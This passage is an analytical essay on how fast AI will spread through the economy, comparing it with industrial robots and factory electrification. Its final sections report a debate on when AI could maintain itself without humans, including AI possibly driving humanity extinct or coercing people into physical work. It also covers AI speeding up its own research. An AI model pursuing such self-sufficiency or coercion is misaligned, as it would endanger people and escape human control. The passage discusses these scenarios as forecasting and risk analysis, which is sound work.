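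The comparison is rough, because time spent with a chatbot is not the same as a share of tasks and understates the work of AI agents. AI use is growing quickly. If it passes 4.6% within a few years, Acemoglu's ceiling will have been too low. His estimate of the gain could still be about right if AI saves less on each task than the experiments suggest.

In the earlier curves, American firms' use of AI takes about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, if all of them eventually use it, and the world's industrial robots take 29 years. Neither curve measures the share of work done with the technology, but both speeds can be tried in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, which assumes that the whole 6.8% gain arrives within ten years. If AI starts at 5% of its ceiling, the average gain over the next decade falls from 0.68 percentage points a year to 0.56 at the nine-year speed, and to 0.1 at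 the robots' speed.

Researchers could improve on these trial values by collecting dates. Most surveys record whether a firm uses a technology, but forecasting growth requires knowing when the firm bought it, when it first did useful work and when it took over most of its intended job. The factory studies contain a few intervals between such dates, from days at Coventry Industries to almost seven years at the Arizona company that struggled to find a job for its robot. Similar dates for several hundred AI projects, including abandoned ones, would provide a distribution of lags.

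The ceiling is the hardest of the three to observe, because firms that will never adopt look the same in a survey as firms that have not adopted yet. Interviews can help tell them apart. The roofing-parts maker who wanted a robot counts toward the ceiling if a large enough order is likely to come, but a shop whose batches will always be too small does not, unless integration becomes much cheaper. The office equivalent of that shop might be a task where checking AI's answer takes as long as doing the work. If half the tasks a forecaster had counted as worth automating were like this, every growth figure in the logistic table would halve.

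## Does the robot evidence carry over to AI?

Industrial robots could weld, load and stack long before most factories used them, largely because fitting them into production was slow and expensive. AI systems also have to fit into existing firms, so by analogy, AI could take decades to change the economy, however fast the models improve.

The analogy can fail in two ways. AI may not face whatever slowed the robots down, such as the need to build and install every machine. Or AI adoption may be slow too, but the delay may not matter to the forecast. For example, knowing how long accountants take to reorganise their offices is little help in predicting when AI will be able to break into a power station's computers.

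### The case for slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them and from deciding to adopt those products. Firms, lawmakers and professions then have to change their procedures and rules. Each step has its own speed limit, and developers often cannot improve a product until people have used it.

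Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, illustrates the last point with two AI systems. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken some 20 years to develop, because the company had to test each version on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable work is more like driving than chess.

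Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also point out that staff know a lot that their organisations never write down, so developers cannot train a model on it.

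A count of AI users can mislead, as a count of firms with robots can, because neither measures how much the technology is used. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that, measured by amount of use, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did.

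### How factories electrified

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* draws heavily on the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years to show up in productivity because owners had to redesign their buildings. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructed that history from the accounts of engineers who took part.

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

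Factories probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories changed to "group drive", in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. A few manufacturers gave every machine its own motor, but this system, called "unit drive", became the most common only after the First World War.

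Electricity saved fuel, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production. Owners gained far more from being able to rearrange the factory. With unit drive, where each machine had its own motor, they could place machines in the order of the work and run cranes where the shafts had been. Manufacturers often reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
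|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 shares, with a ceiling of 100%, takes about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The rough fit for the world's industrial robots gave 29 years.

Electricity's share of power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, while output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade the share rose by 25 points and output per hour by 72%. Devine links the jump in output per hour to the spread of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, though this is unlikely to be the only cause. A forecaster in 1919 who knew only that motors supplied half of the power could not have known that most of the benefit was still to come. Forecasters who rely on counts of chatbot users could misjudge AI's remaining benefit in the same way.

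Owners had good reasons to wait. Few wanted to write off a working steam engine, and most machine tools were not built to take a motor. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for motors. New factories could start with the new layout, but some old ones kept their shafts for decades, including a shoe factory in Maine that used them until 1962.

Besides redesign, access to power caused delays, because many small firms could not get electricity until utilities expanded. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with those that did not. It attributes delays in adoption to power transmission and finance. The International Monetary Fund (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains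 from steam came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that AI's effects will take 40 years to appear because electricity's did. Part of electricity's delay came from waiting for power lines, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. The historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, warns that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to find a comforting story, which can mislead them. The slow pace of electrification is comforting to anyone who wants more time to prepare for AI. But Aghion and Bunel used the same history to predict large gains within a few years, because they started counting from the 1990s.

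### What changed by November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress does.

Kapoor and colleagues now pay much more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the 2025 essay, they rejected scenarios of a sudden leap in AI's abilities and saw no need to consider anything but gradual change. The new organisation plans to test regularly how close AI is to doing open-ended research, partly as an early warning. In its first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and its performance on tasks where success is easy to check, which has improved rapidly.

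They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. They want to know, for example, whether regulators and researchers could speed up clinical trials, which will still take years even if AI discovers drugs faster. This weakens any forecast that simply extends past delays, because governments and firms can lengthen a delay, or shorten it once they know its cause. The 2025 essay was partly a recommendation to keep people in control of AI, so its slow timetable depends partly on whether companies and governments follow that advice.

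### Five objections to the analogy

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues distinguish how quickly highly capable AI would transform the economy (the "diffusion crux") from how quickly AI would improve after matching people at key mental tasks (the "takeoff crux"). Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The report's claim that electricity "did not produce measurable productivity gains for decades" needs qualifying. It may describe national statistics fairly, but the North Carolina factories that electrified did become more productive. Early users of AI could likewise do well for years before economists see any effect in national figures.

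Current data cannot settle how quickly AI will diffuse through the economy, as Sarma and colleagues recognise. Wide use with little effect on national productivity is what one would expect from either a slow technology or a fast one in its early years. People who expect rapid change argue that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that make their history a poor guide.

#### Software costs almost nothing to copy

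A manufacturer has to build every robot and someone has to install it, but a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and run as many copies as its computers allow. Second Thoughts cites a suggestion by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google could one day make a million copies of AI equivalents of its best engineers, with their judgement and unwritten know-how. Small manufacturers that cannot find one good engineer would benefit greatly from such copies.

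But every copy of an AI system starts with the same information, while much of the work of integration concerns what is different about each firm. Epic could copy its sepsis software to any number of hospitals, but the tool's accuracy did not carry over.

Copying an AI system helps most where many firms do the same job in the same way. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that sharing one computer vision system among many firms would make far more of the work worth automating. The robot evidence is therefore a poor guide to standard tasks such as translation or routine programming, but it remains relevant where a model has to learn one company's parts, customers and exceptions.

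#### AI can do the integration work itself

The robots in the factory studies spread slowly mainly because companies had to integrate them into each workplace, which is largely skilled work. AI developers are trying to automate skilled work, so this obstacle could disappear. Unlike the robots, a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt to a job as a newly hired, experienced engineer does, by reading the files, asking colleagues questions and working out how to be useful.

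The best reply is that some of the time goes on waiting. If a project needs E months of engineering and W months for everything else, and AI makes the engineering s times faster, the project takes

New duration = W + E / s

Suppose a factory project takes 24 months, of which 16 are engineering. The other eight are spent on safety approval, trial runs and waiting for a quiet period when the line can be stopped. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 9.6 months, and even instant engineering would only cut it to eight. Faster programming would have made little difference to the Navy contractor that waited four years for approval of its robot's welds.

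A threefold gain would still be important. If every firm's delay fell to a third, a technology that would have taken 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling would take 10 years.

Electrification offers a partial test, because some suppliers took over their customers' integration costs. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Devine thinks that utilities did much to spread unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, especially in the 1910s. They had less success with firms that already generated their own power, because those firms did not want to abandon equipment they had paid for. AI companies that send engineers to their customers for free may also have more success with new operations than with old ones.

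It is also unclear when AI will be good enough to reorganise a workplace. The task is open-ended and has no automatic test of success, so it is the kind of work where Kapoor and colleagues see AI falling behind. Of the five objections, this one could shorten the lag most if it proves right, but the factory visits cannot show whether or when it will.

#### New firms can displace slow ones

An established company may never reorganise around AI, but a new one can build around it from the start and take the older company's customers. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could outcompete more cautious organisations.

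The history of factories partly supports this. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have made it very awkward to power the machines from a central shaft. Amazon kept its newest automation for new warehouses, and McElheran and colleagues found that most of the early loss from adopting AI occurred at older plants.

New firms need time to grow, however. If firms built around AI start with 1% of an industry's sales and double their share every two years, they need about 11 years to reach half the market, or just under six if they double it every year. An online translation service might grow that fast. A maker of aircraft parts has to win approval from customers who may take years to trust a new supplier, and hospitals and law firms face licensing rules and lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability, regulation and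 consumers' preferences to restrain companies that move too quickly.

The factory visits provide little evidence against this objection, because they missed firms that competitors had driven out of business.

#### High returns would attract capital

Small manufacturers turned down robots because they would have taken too long to pay for themselves. If AI made similar projects pay for themselves in weeks, banks would lend, integrators would train more staff and investors would pay for new plants. Delays caused by a lack of money or engineers would shrink.

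High returns do not always make a firm more willing to stop and reorganise. During the pandemic, warehouse managers refused large automation projects because orders were surging, and Tesla's conveyor network failed despite ample funding.

Returns also depend on whether customers want more of the product. A manufacturer that halves its costs but sells only slightly more has little reason to build a second factory. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticises economists for studying how AI might raise productivity while rarely asking what people would do with the extra output. It cites scenarios from Anthropic in which the economy grows by 2.4% to 15.4% a year. Growth at the upper end would require customers to find uses for a great many new goods and services.

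Capital should therefore speed adoption most where demand is large and a company can build from scratch. Data centres and chip factories fit that description much better than a family machine shop.

#### AI may matter first inside AI research

AI companies can use a new model in their own work before any customer has it. Their staff are engineers, their data are already digital, and their managers want the technology to succeed. They have no 20-year-old presses to connect and need no anchor job. Sarma and colleagues say AI could speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or weeks, and that this could happen inside laboratories before the wider economy changes much.

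The replies to this objection concern the limits of research, not how firms adopt technology. Researchers may run out of computing power for experiments, or new ideas may become harder to find. The rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' tests suggest that AI agents could not yet replace a research team in mid-2026, although a company could gain a good deal from agents that only write code and run experiments.

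In Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument, slow adoption also slows research if developers need experience from real users to improve a model. This is plausible for a hospital tool or a robot, but much less so for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and the model can practise without users, as AlphaZero did. Slow adoption could also reduce the income that pays for larger models, but investors can cover losses for years if they expect a large reward.

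### An industrial explosion

Faster AI research would not by itself produce more steel, houses or robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers how physical production would change after AI had overtaken people at mental work. They call the note rough and have limited confidence in its methods. They expect physical production to change later than mental work, and more slowly at first, because making millions of robots takes years while copying software takes moments.

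They divide the process into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots build more robots without human help. Their number might at first double in about a year.
- **Nanotechnology.** Tiny machines build other machines, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

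The tenfold figure combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling as people leave office jobs for manual ones. The tripling comes from the gap between the best firms and the average. Some of that gap probably exists because the best firms already have better workers and machines, so multiplying the figures may count the same advantage twice. Collecting information is also easier than acting on it. The Ohio manufacturer tracked its employees' every task but did not know what to do with most of the data. A much better adviser would help firms act on such data, provided managers and workers accepted its advice.

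#### How quickly robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar arrive at the one-year doubling time in two ways. One uses American manufacturing, whose output in 2022, after subtracting purchased materials and services, was worth about half as much as its physical capital. If all of that output were new machinery and buildings, the capital could double in about two years. They think superhuman AI management could cut this to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that would have to grow alongside the factories.

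Their other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. They assume it works around the clock and does as much as six American labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, so it produces $240,000 of value a year and pays for itself in five months. They then lengthen the payback time to between one and two years, because robots would need new factories and building quickly costs more. Finally, they shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

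Integration costs would lengthen the payback period in the same example. If a humanoid's price, like a conventional arm's, were only a quarter of the installed cost, the total would be $400,000 and payback would take 20 months instead of five. A humanoid might need less equipment around it, and AI could do much of the engineering, so this figure is pessimistic. Even so, 20 months is far shorter than the decades robots have taken to spread so far. Once machines can do all the work of making and installing other machines, today's integration costs no longer imply slow growth.

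That condition is very demanding. The world had 5 million industrial robots in 2025. That number would pass a billion in less than eight years if it doubled every year, but would take more than 60 years at 2025's growth rate of 9%. Factory evidence helps forecasters judge how long the slower rate will last, but it does not limit the rate after robots can reproduce themselves. Forethought expects growth to accelerate further, with the number of robots doubling between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles.

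### Could AI run its own factories?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself going without people. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that control enough mines, power plants, chip factories and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died.

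Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that the robots mainly lack good enough software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands, and that they break down too often and cost too much to repair. Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots drove along pavements at four miles an hour and, six years before the debate, seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance and low profit margins held them back, much as running costs and small orders held back robots in machine shops.

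The number of robots required also matters. Suppose makers produce 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double production every year. If none wear out, there will be a million after about seven years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after 17. At that pace, the "millions" of bodies Cotra speaks of could be built within ten years, but the 100 million or a billion Lee speaks of would take longer. Part of their disagreement would therefore remain even if they agreed on how good the robots were.

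#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of specialists would take with them knowledge such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since AI developers already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Cotra also suggests that more general AI might manage without that training, by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

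Factory studies mostly support Lee's description of the problem. The best milling machines in one Ohio shop needed machinists with many years of experience, and the experts at a welding company could not always tell why a weld had failed. But these cases do not show how long AI would take to acquire such knowledge if a company recorded everything and let the AI experiment.

Cotra's point about profit is convincing for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of smaller businesses that supply them. The interviewer, Clara Collier, raised this problem, and Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would handle the less profitable tasks. If so, self-sufficiency depends on robots that can move between many small, varied jobs, and high-mix manufacturers have been unable to buy such robots.

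Lee accepts that a weaker version could come a decade or more earlier. In that version, AI could make all the important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces did the physical work. Cotra thinks a large AI population might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because somebody would have to be at each remote mine or telephone pole to do the 1% of the job that a robot could not.

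### Offices, factories and dangerous capabilities

The robot evidence is useful, to different degrees, for forecasting when AI will change office work and when it will change physical production. It is of very little use for forecasting when AI will acquire dangerous capabilities.

For office work, forecasters now have direct evidence on AI, which should count for more than an analogy with robots. Office AI faces fewer obstacles than robots did, so the robots' 29-year curve is best treated as a slow case. Carl Benedikt Frey, whose work with Osborne produced the 47% figure, is more pessimistic. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he doubts that AI will match even the short boom around 2000, when American output per hour grew by about 3% a year. He cites a measure that removes the effects of the business cycle, by which labour productivity grew by only 0.2%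 in the year to the end of 2025. That is evidence against a boom having already begun, but the figures for 1919 show that one could still start later.

The evidence applies most directly to physical production, where AI-driven robots have to work with the same buildings, old machines and safety rules as earlier robots. Until robots need much less engineering for each new job, forecasters should expect a long lag there. The trials at BMW and Mercedes-Benz have not yet shown such a reduction.

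AI has to change the work of a great many firms to raise national productivity by 1%, but its dangerous capabilities could do harm without spreading through the economy. One capable model and a few users may be enough to help with a serious cyberattack, and the victims do not need to have adopted AI, because their computers are already connected to the internet.

In the slowest case of the earlier growth calculation, a technology adds an average of only 0.03 percentage points a year over the next decade, which is too little for economists to detect. A model with dangerous abilities could exist throughout that decade while productivity figures, job statistics and factory visits showed little change. Slow adoption would not show that such a model was near, either. Forecasters have to test models directly to find out whether they have dangerous abilities.

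Some dangers depend on physical production. A harmful virus can be designed on a computer, but making it takes equipment and practical skill. Cotra thinks AI systems would probably have to be self-sufficient before they could drive humanity extinct, and slow progress in robotics would delay self-sufficiency. But AI that could persuade, pay or force people to do its physical work would need fewer robots, and Lee expects AI to be able to direct a whole society's workers long before robots can replace them.
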